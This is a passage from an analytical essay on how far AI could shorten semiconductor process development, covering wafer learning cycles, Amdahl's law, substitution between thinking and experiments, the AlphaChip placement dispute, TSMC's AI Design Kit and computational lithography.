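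Coleman's list of what would change his mind has the same gap. It omits the strongest evidence about development time, which would be an AI-led team bringing a new node to normal yield in far fewer runs than usual. Besides the growth in ASML's output, he would be impressed by concrete that reached full strength in hours, or by a new way of printing fine patterns that made EUV unnecessary. He would also reconsider if simulation could predict yield without wafer runs, or if automation had removed the need for repeated physical trials in an industry such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals. He sees no plausible route to any of these at present. He thinks simulation would need essentially perfect physics at the nanometre scale, and points out that we cannot even simulate waves on a beach that well. But an engineer can design a sea wall without predicting every wave, and a simulation that ruled out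 half of the bad recipes would be useful even if it could not replace wafer runs.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, considers how researchers could speed up their work by running fewer experiments, running each one faster, learning more from each, running many at once, or choosing better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. That ratio is conjecture, and the evidence for it is a set of historical cases in which people had the means to invent something but took centuries to do so. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. Such oversights are probably rarer in the semiconductor industry, where thousands of well-paid specialists look for improvements every day, although they can see only their own company's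 data.

*Think Twice* describes a drug-screening machine that runs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 nanolitres of each compound. Fabs already test many patterns at once, since one wafer has room for thousands of test structures. Recipes are harder to test in parallel because most tools expose the whole wafer to the same gas, pressure and temperature, so each wafer normally tests only one recipe per step. Fabs can test more recipes at once by using more wafers, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

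*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up despite slow experiments. Radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within about six years. The paper estimates that the pace of invention was three to four times the pre-war rate, though it acknowledges that the exact factor is subjective. A similar gain would have brought N2 to volume production in 18 months to two years. But the wartime projects had much more money and equipment as well as more scientists, so they can't show what extra thinking would achieve with the same number of tools.

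### Learning inside companies

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn to do useful work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and within hours could beat any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests, which produced better data. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that AI cannot overcome external limits just by improving its own design.

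The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, AI took decades to learn to drive because it learned too little from each hour on the road, and future AI need not be as inefficient as today's, or only as efficient as people. This is a good reply to any claim that a new process needs a fixed number of wafers, but a weaker one to concerns about the time each wafer takes. A learner driver sees the result of a bad turn within a second, while an engineer may not see the result of a bad etch for three months. Even an AI that learned everything possible from that wafer would have to wait just as long for it.

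Safety concerns limit experiments less in a fab than on a road. A bad recipe can ruin wafers and contaminate a tool, but it seldom endangers anyone, and chipmakers expect to sacrifice test wafers. The hard limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from the social harm that can result from experiments on people and organisations, such as drug trials and economic policies. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so their argument does not directly address superhuman AI.

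Narayanan and Kapoor's point about knowledge applies to fabs much better. Like Forethought, they note that much expertise is unwritten, and they add that an AI may have to learn it on the job, separately in each company. TSMC's engineers may know which tool behaves oddly after cleaning, even if nobody has written it down. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and that the full benefits took decades to appear. A fab might gain just as little from AI if it gave the AI its engineers' reports to read but kept its weekly meetings and large batches. Redesigning the development line around an AI that can make decisions at any hour would also take time, but a company would need to do it only once and could still benefit from it at later nodes.

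How long such changes take will depend partly on who makes them. The AI Futures Project expects the boldest users to set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It accepts that AI faces more barriers in factories, especially where companies must build robots and refit plants, but thinks companies can overcome them. *AI is not normal technology* adds that a gradual start would not show that AI will follow the course of earlier technologies. A process engineer can ask a chatbot for advice as easily as a doctor can, but an AI that chooses what runs on a development line needs access to tools and records that only the chipmaker can grant. Very few companies develop leading nodes, so there may be no bold newcomer to force the others to hurry, but if one gained a year on its rivals, the rest would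 have a strong reason to follow.

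## How much faster the whole becomes when only the thinking speeds up

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the optimists and the sceptics. Amodei expects slow experiments to hold back even very capable AI at first, and the AI to find ways around many of them later. How much time that would save in a fab depends on how the parts of a development schedule add up. Optimists and sceptics can agree on that calculation, even though they would use different numbers.

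### Returns to intelligence

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies have no bodies, but they can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people which experiments to run. He compares adding intelligence to hiring more pilots for an air force, which helps little once the air force has run out of planes.

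Amodei then lists what might limit progress when intelligence is plentiful, and each item has a counterpart in a fab. The outside world moves at its own speed, as a wafer does through the production line. Data may be missing, for instance because no tool measured the bottom of a hole. Some events are inherently unpredictable, such as where the next particle will land. People impose constraints, such as secrecy between a chipmaker and its suppliers. Physical laws can't be broken. Amodei names hardware and materials science among the fields where experiments may take an irreducible amount of time, and adds that many experiments have to be done in sequence. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce.

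He expects all of these limits except physical laws to loosen over time. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. A chipmaker might benefit similarly from a microscope that could find buried residue long before the chip was finished. But somebody would have to develop, build and install that microscope, so the first node AI worked on would probably gain less than the ones after it.

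Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt. The tenfold figure is for the whole field, and much of the speed-up comes from doing many things at once. He thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another, and he still allows about a year for a single drug, from start to finish.

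A node can't gain as much from parallel work, because its thousand or more steps must all succeed on the same wafer and the slowest problem delays the whole node. Amodei's evidence for the value of talent also fits some parts of process development better than others. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. An overlooked idea like that could save years in the early research on a node, when engineers are choosing transistors and materials, but seems less likely to replace the long search for small defects that follows.

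In a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent such bottlenecks. Probably nobody can be, but a chipmaker needs a way to be found in time for the node it is working on.

### Adding up the weeks

Suppose a node needs N learning cycles in succession. Each takes w weeks to make the wafers, m weeks to measure them and a weeks to analyse the results and decide what to change. The development time is then

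T = N × (w + m + a) + D + Q

D is the time lost waiting for new tools, and Q is the time spent on qualification. Both count only delays that don't overlap with the cycles. Experiments that run side by side count as one cycle. Faster thinking lowers a, and better judgement may also lower N. An AI could lower the other terms only by changing something in the factory, the tools or the tests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a development cycle takes 16 weeks, with 12 for processing wafers, 1 for measurement and 3 for analysis. If analysis took no time, the cycle would last 13 weeks and the work would go 1.23 times as fast. Halving the wafer time as well would shorten the cycle to 7 weeks, making the work 2.3 times as fast. If developing the node also took half as many cycles, the work would go 4.6 times as fast.

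Delays outside the cycles reduce these gains. The table below assumes eight cycles and another 26 weeks for tools and qualification. The total is 154 weeks, close to the three years N2 took from baseline setup to volume production. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Weeks per cycle | Cycles | Total weeks | Speed-up of the cycles | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
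| None | 16 | 8 | 154 | 1 | 1 |
| No analysis time | 13 | 8 | 130 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Half the wafer time | 7 | 8 | 82 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Half the cycles | 7 | 4 | 54 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

The result depends mostly on the number of cycles and the wafer time. In the original schedule, 10% fewer cycles would cut the time spent in cycles by 10%, and 10% less wafer time would cut it by 7.5%. Cutting analysis time by 10% would save less than 2%.

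Computer designers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share f of the total time and becomes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Thinking takes 3 weeks of the 16-week cycle, so f is 3/16. Thinking ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 1.20, and thinking a million times as fast gives 1.23, so almost all of the benefit comes from the first factor of ten. For faster thinking alone to make the cycle ten times as fast, f would have to be at least 90%, which means engineers would have to spend at least 117 weeks thinking for every 13 weeks of wafer processing and measurement.

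The speedup on a real schedule could be smaller or larger than in the example. A full run at 2 nanometres typically takes 120 days, or about 17 weeks, and at that length instant analysis would make the cycle only 1.17 times as fast. Engineers also analyse one lot while the next is in the line, so some of their analysis already adds no time to the schedule. But the speedup could be larger if some lots sit in the line until an engineer decides what to do with them, because that part of the wafer time may really be thinking time.

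Faster analysis speeds up short loops much more. If the wafers take one week, measurement takes one and analysis still takes three, instant analysis makes the cycle 2.5 times as fast. Faster thinking should therefore help most in early research, where engineers can answer many questions with short loops, and least in later yield work, where they need finished chips.

### A month of machine time

The same arithmetic came up in an older argument about Moore's Law, in which computer simulation was the slow step. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a December 2008 post, imagines giving engineers at Intel, the American chipmaker, sealed computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that computing power would then double in about 17 months instead of 18, because he didn't think computers were what held Intel back.

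Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, including two years in its process engineering area, disagreed in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He thought that with computers from ten years ahead, Intel would complete a chip design cycle hundreds of times faster. He assumed no gain for process development, because it needs a lot of physical experiments and "much of that wouldn't go faster". He called this assumption very conservative and said he had never been a process designer.

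Harris also described a colleague who worked out how to watch the electrical activity of a running chip with an electron microscope, and wrote much of the software to do it. The colleague used the technique to find the source of serious process problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. Clever thinking like this can save engineers cycles of guesswork, even though it doesn't make a wafer move any faster.

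In May 2012, LessWrong readers returned to Harris's comments. One argued that each generation of chips needs long simulations on the previous generation's computers, however intelligent the designers are. Another replied that if each year of progress required a solid month of computer time, removing all the human work would make progress twelve times as fast, and extra intelligence could raise that further only by shortening the month. The commenter considered a twelvefold speedup pretty fast, though not the sudden takeoff that some people expect.

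A twelvefold gain is possible in that case only because the machines take up so little of the year. In the 16-week example, wafers and measurement take 13 weeks, so the whole process can become at most 1.23 times as fast. Better computers can also shorten simulations, at least if the chips being simulated don't grow more complex at the same rate, but they can't speed up the growth of a film that takes an hour.

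The commenter who proposed the twelvefold cap doubted that simulation was limiting Intel. If the simulations had to run in sequence, Moore's Law should have stalled when processor clock speeds stopped rising, and it didn't. If Intel could split them among many machines, it could have bought more machines and got ahead. The other commenter answered that Moore's Law is largely a business plan that the industry shares, and that Intel bought enough computing to stay on schedule at the lowest cost. In this view, it is a nuisance for an engineer to spend 30% of the day waiting for simulations, but removing the wait has limited value.

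If that is right, past schedules are an unreliable guide to how fast a node could be ready. Some of N2's six years may reflect what TSMC thought worth paying for, such as the number of tools it set aside for test wafers. A chipmaker in more of a hurry could spend more on these things, even without AI.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists treat the problem with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a common one to AI research, where experiments run on computers:

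Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking. All three equal 1 today. The weight α reflects how much experiments matter, and ρ describes how well thinking and experiments can replace each other. Many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is below 0, thinking and experiments are complements. With the supply of experiments, K, fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ), however much researchers think. If ρ is above 0, they are substitutes, and enough thinking would produce progress without any experiments. If ρ is 0, the pace has no ceiling, and the formula takes the form that Davidson and colleagues used for chip research. The following values assume α is 0.5 and the supply of experiments stays the same.

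| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the thinking | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

At a ρ of −1, the formula is Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. Adding up weeks with a fixed number of cycles therefore means assuming that thinking and experiments are fairly strong complements. When better thinking also reduces the number of cycles, it is replacing experiments, and a ρ closer to 0 fits better. Forethought and Coleman disagree largely about how far thinking can replace experiments.

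The table also shows why it is hard to tell from past experience which of the four cases is right. Their speedups differ by less than a factor of two with ten times as much thinking, but by a factor of 16 with a thousand times as much. According to Forethought, economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold.

Those estimates put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at a factor between 2 and 100. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4. Forethought thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It argues that the economic data mostly capture the effect of more workers, while AI would also supply smarter and faster ones. It also argues that researchers could learn from smaller experiments, and that more efficient algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same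 computers. These reasons are sensible, but the range rests on them and on conversations with AI researchers. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how each company's computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies shift heavily towards computing when it gets cheaper, computing and labour are probably good substitutes. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace computing very well.

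But AI models also grew enormously over the decade, so experiments close to the size of the largest models became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at about zero, a value at which extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of experiments rises too. So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

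The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company devoted to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently, and a value below 1 indicates complements.

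Theoretical work in 2026 has not settled the value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that computing power for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that the feedback from better AI to faster research may weaken as human labour, computing power or data run short.

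Even a reliable figure for AI research might not apply to wafers. An AI company that finds an algorithm twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on the same computers the next day. A fab has no equally general way to double its experiments. Engineers can run a smaller experiment, the short loop, but it can't reveal a fault that appears only when step 350 acts on the result of step 50. Forethought itself says that abundant thinking would help a washing machine factory much less than AI research, and that the factory has no clear equivalent of the smaller experiment. A fab's development line probably falls between the two.

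The production function also includes how many experiments a company can run, but not how long each one takes. An AI company can often shorten an experiment by spreading it over more computers. A chipmaker can buy more tools to shorten queues and process more wafers at once, but each wafer still has to go through the steps in order. Even with enough tools to make K very large, a full run would still take weeks.

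### Research that AI already leads

AI companies give an early indication of what happens when AI takes over part of the thinking. Anthropic rated its Claude models as leading 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026. In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's safety and capability report, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of that research.

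Amdahl's law makes the combination unsurprising. If the work Claude led had once taken 26% of research time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to eliminate half of the research time. The comparison is loose, because work that Claude leads still takes time, and Claude may also speed up the work that people lead. Anthropic also used its own models to make the rating. But many experiments on AI models finish within hours or days, so a chipmaker whose AI led the same share of process development would probably gain less.

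## AI in chip layout and computational lithography

Engineers do chip layout and computational lithography almost entirely on computers, so AI could speed up both without waiting for wafers. Layout determines where each circuit goes on the chip, and computational lithography calculates the mask patterns that will print those circuits. Companies claim large speed-ups in both, but they shorten process development only if the fab would otherwise have had to wait for the results.

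### Placing components on a chip

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a computing unit. Each block has a netlist, which Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a graph of components joined by wires. Some components are macros, large ready-made units such as memory arrays. The others are small logic gates called standard cells, and a block may contain millions of them.

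Placement means giving every component a position. Short wires make a chip faster and save power, so connected components should sit close together, but not so close that there is no room for the wires between them. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method quickly finds the best answer for every large block. Ariane, a small processor core that researchers often use as a test, has 133 macros. On a 30-by-30 grid, there are about 10^388 ways to give each macro its own position, though the macros would overlap in many of them.

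Engineers therefore settle for a good arrangement. One method, simulated annealing, dates from the 1980s. The program starts with any arrangement and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that improve the arrangement and, early in the run, some that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent one.

### How AlphaChip works

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. The team worked at Google. They wrote that laying out a chip took engineers months of intense effort, and that their method took under six hours. Google later named the method AlphaChip. It works like this:

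1. A program divides the block's area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters, often about a thousand of them.
2. A neural network places the macros on the grid one at a time.
3. A simpler method places the clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected components together.
4. The program scores the complete arrangement and adjusts the neural network.
5. After thousands of attempts, a commercial tool takes the best arrangement, positions the individual cells and draws the wires.

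In conference slides about the method, Groeneveld estimates that it takes about 25,000 attempts at roughly one second each, followed by four to eight hours in the commercial tool.

With so many attempts, the score has to be quick to compute. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used this version, in which a lower cost is better:

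cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires must pass through the same space. On a version of Ariane that Google released, AlphaChip scored 0.092 for wire length, 0.509 for density and 0.829 for congestion, for a combined cost of 0.76. The cost doesn't account for whether signals arrive on time, which designers can check only with the commercial tool.

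AlphaChip can learn from earlier chip blocks, and Google pre-trained it on 20 of them before testing it on new ones. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, a network without this pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained network produced in six.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers doubted that the method was better than older ones. In 2022, an unpublished paper from inside Google claimed that a well-built version of simulated annealing beat the method. Goldie and colleagues say that a Google committee found that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions. In February 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues published an outside test in which annealing again did better than the method, as did human experts. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher who had worked on the internal paper, then combined the two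 studies in a critical review that alleged misconduct.

Goldie and colleagues rejected the allegations, objecting that the outside test had skipped pre-training, used far less computing power and stopped the training too early. It had also used circuits for 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google's work was at 7 nanometres and below. By their account, the journal Nature investigated the original paper, found little to correct and published an addendum in September 2024. They also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip for 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive generations of its AI chips. In a blind comparison at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 of 20 blocks and another on 15, but the tools' licences forbid publishing the details.

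Cheng and colleagues repeated their study in 2025 to answer these objections. They started from Google's pre-trained network, trained it for twice the recommended time and added circuits at 7 nanometres. In nine comparisons, annealing had a lower cost-function value than AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip did better on a measure of timing in six. Human experts mostly beat AlphaChip on the larger designs. AlphaChip took between 36 and 189 hours per block, compared with 7 to 12 for annealing and less than two for a commercial tool. Google's machines would have been about 2.6 times as fast, which narrows the gap with annealing but doesn't close it.

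The study also showed that the score AlphaChip minimises was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good layouts of Ariane by this score and by the final measures. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 and 0.09 for two measures of timing. A program that minimised the score might therefore produce a chip that was no faster. AI in process development could have the same problem if it optimised a quick measurement that predicted yield poorly.

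As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of Google's claims. AlphaChip may work better on Google's secret production blocks than on public circuits, and Google had little reason to use inferior layouts in its own chips. Both sides also had something to gain. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, Kahng had helped develop one of the older methods, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company to automate chip design. The public evidence suggests that AlphaChip is useful but gives little reason to think it outperforms the best conventional methods.

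Human experts took less than 12 hours for each test circuit, which may be the most informative result for design schedules. If one good placement takes less than a day, most of the months that engineers spend on layout must go to other work, much of it probably redoing the layout when the logic changes or the signals arrive too late. The Japanese technology writer 大原 (2026), in *AIなしではもはや限界 TSMCが明かすメモリー開発にAIが不可欠となった現実*, describes a Broadcom processor core for TSMC's N7 process whose physical design took a year to optimise, in four rounds of three months. Placing the macros in six hours would barely shorten such a round, but an AI that could run the whole round might save months.

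### Agents that run the design software

Newer tools are meant to automate the whole round. AI agents, which are programs built on large language models, operate the design software, read its results and decide what to try next. In April 2026, the software company Cadence announced that it was working with TSMC to adapt its tools for such agents.

TSMC presented its AI Design Kit at workshops in Tokyo and Munich in November 2026. Chip designers already receive a process design kit, which contains the rules a layout must obey and electrical models of the transistors. The AI Design Kit adds TSMC's knowledge of how to apply the rules, in a form that agents can use. According to IT之家's *不眠不休的芯片设计师* (2026), A14 has 3.6 times as many design rules as the N5 family and 4.6 times as many standard cells. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* that some of TSMC's customers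 want to develop a chip in 12 months instead of 18.

According to Clubic's *Comment TSMC compte utiliser des agents IA pour concevoir plus vite*, an engineer using the kit would make a request in ordinary language, and an agent would write the scripts that control placement and wiring for A14, a task that can take people weeks. Another agent would coordinate the trials. If too many wires crossed at one spot, it would have the cells moved and the wiring redone, then check whether signals still arrived in time. Engineers would remain involved.

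TSMC claims that its AI Design Kit makes digital design three to five times as productive and the correction of rule violations 1.5 times as productive, according to マイナビニュース's *半導体設計をAIエージェントが自律化、TSMCが「AI Design Kit」で目指す生産性向上* (2026). It claims up to six times the productivity for analogue and radio circuits, but earlier automation had already roughly tripled it, so the new agents at most about double it.

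These claims are about productivity on certain tasks, not the time it takes to design a chip. If the kit made all the work of turning finished logic into a layout three to five times as fast, that work would have to take between seven and a half and nine months now for the kit to save six months. Broadcom's year of optimisation suggests it can take that long, so the customers' target looks reachable. But Clubic notes that nobody has yet measured the time saved on a whole chip, and TSMC has not said when customers will get the kit.

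Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded in late 2025, has a more ambitious goal. It optimises the whole chip at once instead of block by block, which could reveal better arrangements but also makes the problem much larger. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced in January that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted that the company had no commercial chip on the market and that its case did not rest on public benchmarks. In October, Goldie said that a new chip now takes six months to two years but that it might be possible to design one in a week (Infobae, *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares*, 2026).

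A week would probably not cover the whole design, because Ricursive's tools start after engineers have specified the chip, chosen its architecture, described its logic and verified that description, according to Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*. Other researchers hope to speed up these earlier stages. For example, *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that automated search could explore thousands of architectures in weeks instead of months or years, though this is only a prediction.

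Verification, or checking that a design works as intended, may offer larger savings. It involves hundreds of engineers, according to *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026). Navin Bishnoi of the chip company Marvell told Kumar that AI creates the most value here, because the alternative is a delay costing hundreds of millions of dollars. A missed error can mean having to manufacture the chip again. If correcting the design and making new masks took two months and producing the wafers took another four, an AI that caught the error beforehand would save six months. TSMC's customers hope to save as much time by speeding up the entire design process.

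### Whether a new process waits for layouts

Process developers need layouts well before customers do. During pathfinding, they draw sample circuits with different transistors and wiring rules to see how small and fast each option would make a chip. Engineers call this design-technology co-optimisation, and TSMC used it for A14. If AI could produce good layouts in hours, developers could compare many more options before committing to one. This may be the most useful application of layout AI to a new process, because a poor choice of transistor or wiring could cause problems for years. But developers can't determine from a sample layout whether the fab will be able to make the transistor reliably.

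Developers also need test chips, which are much easier to lay out than a processor because they consist largely of repeated memory cells and simple test structures. Engineers can design the next test chip while wafers with the last one are still being processed. AI might save a few weeks before the first full run, but designing later test chips will seldom delay the fab's work.

Customers start designing products long before the process is ready. TSMC (2026) expects to fully qualify N2A, the automotive version of its 2-nanometre technology, in 2028, but offers design kits that let customers start earlier. For A14, which TSMC plans to produce in volume from 2028, a customer who began an 18-month design in November 2026 would finish in May 2028. If AI cut the work to 12 months, the customer could start in May 2027 and still finish in May 2028. Starting six months later would give TSMC time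 to settle more of the process first, so the customer might have to redo less of the design.

Faster chip design would bring the A14 process forward only if TSMC would otherwise finish it before customers' designs were ready. That doesn't seem to have happened with N2, because the first customer's design arrived while TSMC was still working on yield and reliability. Product chips help a fab find faults that simple test chips miss, so earlier designs could speed up yield learning a little, but they would still have to wait for a process good enough to make them.

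### Why a printed shape differs from its mask

After layout, the chipmaker prints the design on wafers. A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto resist, a light-sensitive coating. A developer then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, depending on the resist, and the pattern that remains guides the next etch. If the mask were a copy of the layout, corners would come out rounded, lines would come out too short, and two lines of the same width could print differently because one had close neighbours and the other stood alone.

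This happens because light spreads out as it passes the edges of a pattern. Finer details send the light out at steeper angles, and the optics collect only part of it, so some of the detail never reaches the wafer. For a repeating pattern of lines, the narrowest printable line is

width = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ depends on the method and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. At that limit, a machine with 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35 can print lines about 36 nanometres wide. Standard EUV machines, with 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, can print lines about 10 nanometres wide. Chipmakers work so close to these limits that the distortions are large.

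A program can calculate the image from the mask. It first blurs the mask pattern M in several ways that depend on the optics, then squares and adds the results:

intensity = Σ wₖ × |hₖ ∗ M|²

Each hₖ describes one kind of blurring, and wₖ is its weight. The program then applies a model of the resist. In the simplest version, the resist changes wherever the light's intensity is above a threshold. These two steps predict what a given mask will print, but the chipmaker needs to find a mask that will print a given shape.

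### Solving for the mask

The standard method is optical proximity correction (OPC), in which a program divides the edges of every shape into short segments and simulates the print. Suppose the end of a line would print 10 nanometres short. The program lengthens the line on the mask by, say, 7 nanometres and simulates again. The line may now print 4 nanometres short, and the change may have made its neighbour too wide, so the program adjusts both and repeats until every edge is close enough to its target. It can also add thin bars that are too small to print but improve the image of the shapes beside them.

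A modern layer can have billions of edges. Each segment affects those around it, and the pattern must still print correctly when the focus or the amount of light is slightly off. The calculation therefore takes a lot of computing, although the program can split the layer into small areas and process many of them at once.

Inverse lithography gives the program more freedom. Instead of moving the edges of existing shapes, it treats the mask as a grid of pixels and looks for the pattern that minimises

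error = Σ |print(M, c) − target|² + penalty(M)

The sum covers different conditions c of focus and light, so the program favours masks that still work when the machine drifts slightly. The penalty discourages patterns that would be hard to make. The program calculates how a change in each pixel would affect the error, adjusts all the pixels a little and repeats. The resulting masks often have curved shapes that engineers would be unlikely to draw, and they tolerate more variation in the fab. For years, chipmakers used inverse lithography mostly on small problem areas, because calculating a whole chip took too long and older mask-writing machines drew curves slowly.

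### What graphics processors and neural networks change

Graphics processors suit computational lithography because they can apply the same blurring calculation to many parts of a mask at once. When NVIDIA launched its cuLitho software in March 2023, it claimed the software made this work up to 40 times faster. It said that 500 of its graphics processor systems could do the work of 40,000 conventional ones, and that a mask that took two weeks to calculate could be ready overnight.

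The reported gain at TSMC is much smaller than the launch claims. In June 2026, NVIDIA put it at 20 to 50% "in cost effectiveness or cycle time" compared with conventional processors, according to Design & Reuse's *NVIDIA and TSMC Bring AI Into Fabs*. The announcement doesn't explain the difference, but it says the gain comes at the same cost of ownership, which may account for most of the difference. In NVIDIA's 2023 example, each graphics system replaced 80 conventional ones. If a graphics system cost as much to buy and run as 53 to 67 conventional ones, the same money would buy only 20 to 50% more computing.

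Another possible reason is that the software speeds up only part of the work. If the steps that took half the original running time became 40 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole calculation would run slightly less than twice as fast. TSMC may also be using some of the extra speed to calculate better masks, which a comparison of time or cost would miss. The 20 to 50% range is probably the better guide to what a chipmaker saves at a fixed budget, while the launch claims are closer to what is possible for one that cares more about time than money.

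Neural networks can reduce the calculation needed to correct a mask. A network trained on earlier masks and their corrections can propose a nearly finished mask, so the conventional program needs fewer rounds to complete it. Another network can replace the slowest parts of the simulation. But if a network got one edge in 100 million badly wrong, a layer with 10 billion edges would contain 100 faults, and any of them could ruin every chip printed from that mask. Engineers therefore still check the result with a slower physical simulation.

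### The resist model still needs wafers

Physicists understand the optics very well, but the resist is harder to predict. Light starts chemical reactions in it, and some of the products spread sideways when the fab heats the wafer. The developer then dissolves the resist at a rate that depends on the resist's exact composition. Lithographers can't calculate all of this accurately from first principles, so they use a simplified model and fit it to measurements.

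To calibrate a lithography model, engineers print thousands of test patterns on wafers at various focus and exposure settings. They measure the printed shapes with an electron microscope and adjust the model until its predictions match. Etching changes the shapes again, so they also measure the wafers after the etch. Changing the resist, the film beneath it or the light source settings can require recalibration.

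AI could choose more informative test patterns and learn more from each image, so calibration would need fewer wafers and measurements. It could also adapt a model from one resist to a similar one. But for a resist with unfamiliar chemistry, it would have little relevant data until somebody had exposed and developed a wafer. This experiment is short, taking days if the fab already has a suitable test mask and probably weeks if it has to make one.

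The larger difficulty is that the process keeps changing during development. If engineers change an etch recipe in month ten, masks calculated with the model from month six may print the wrong shapes. Faster computing lets them recalculate the masks within a day, but they still have to measure wafers from the new etch, make the new masks and run wafers again.

### How much calendar time mask calculation could save

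Mask calculation delays process development when a lot can't start or continue until a new mask arrives. If the calculation takes two weeks, cutting that time by 20 to 50% would save three to seven days, and finishing overnight would save about 13. With a full run of 120 days, saving 13 days would shorten the whole cycle from 134 days to 121, making it about 1.1 times as fast. The gain is usually smaller, because a chipmaker can calculate the masks for later layers while the wafers are going through the earlier ones.

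Many learning cycles need no new masks, because engineers change only a recipe. Suppose a node needs three new sets of masks between baseline setup and volume production, and the fab has to wait the full two weeks for each set's calculation. Finishing each calculation overnight would save about 40 days out of three years. For a customer's chip, the saving would be at most about two weeks for each set of masks, much less than the six months that TSMC's customers hope to save.

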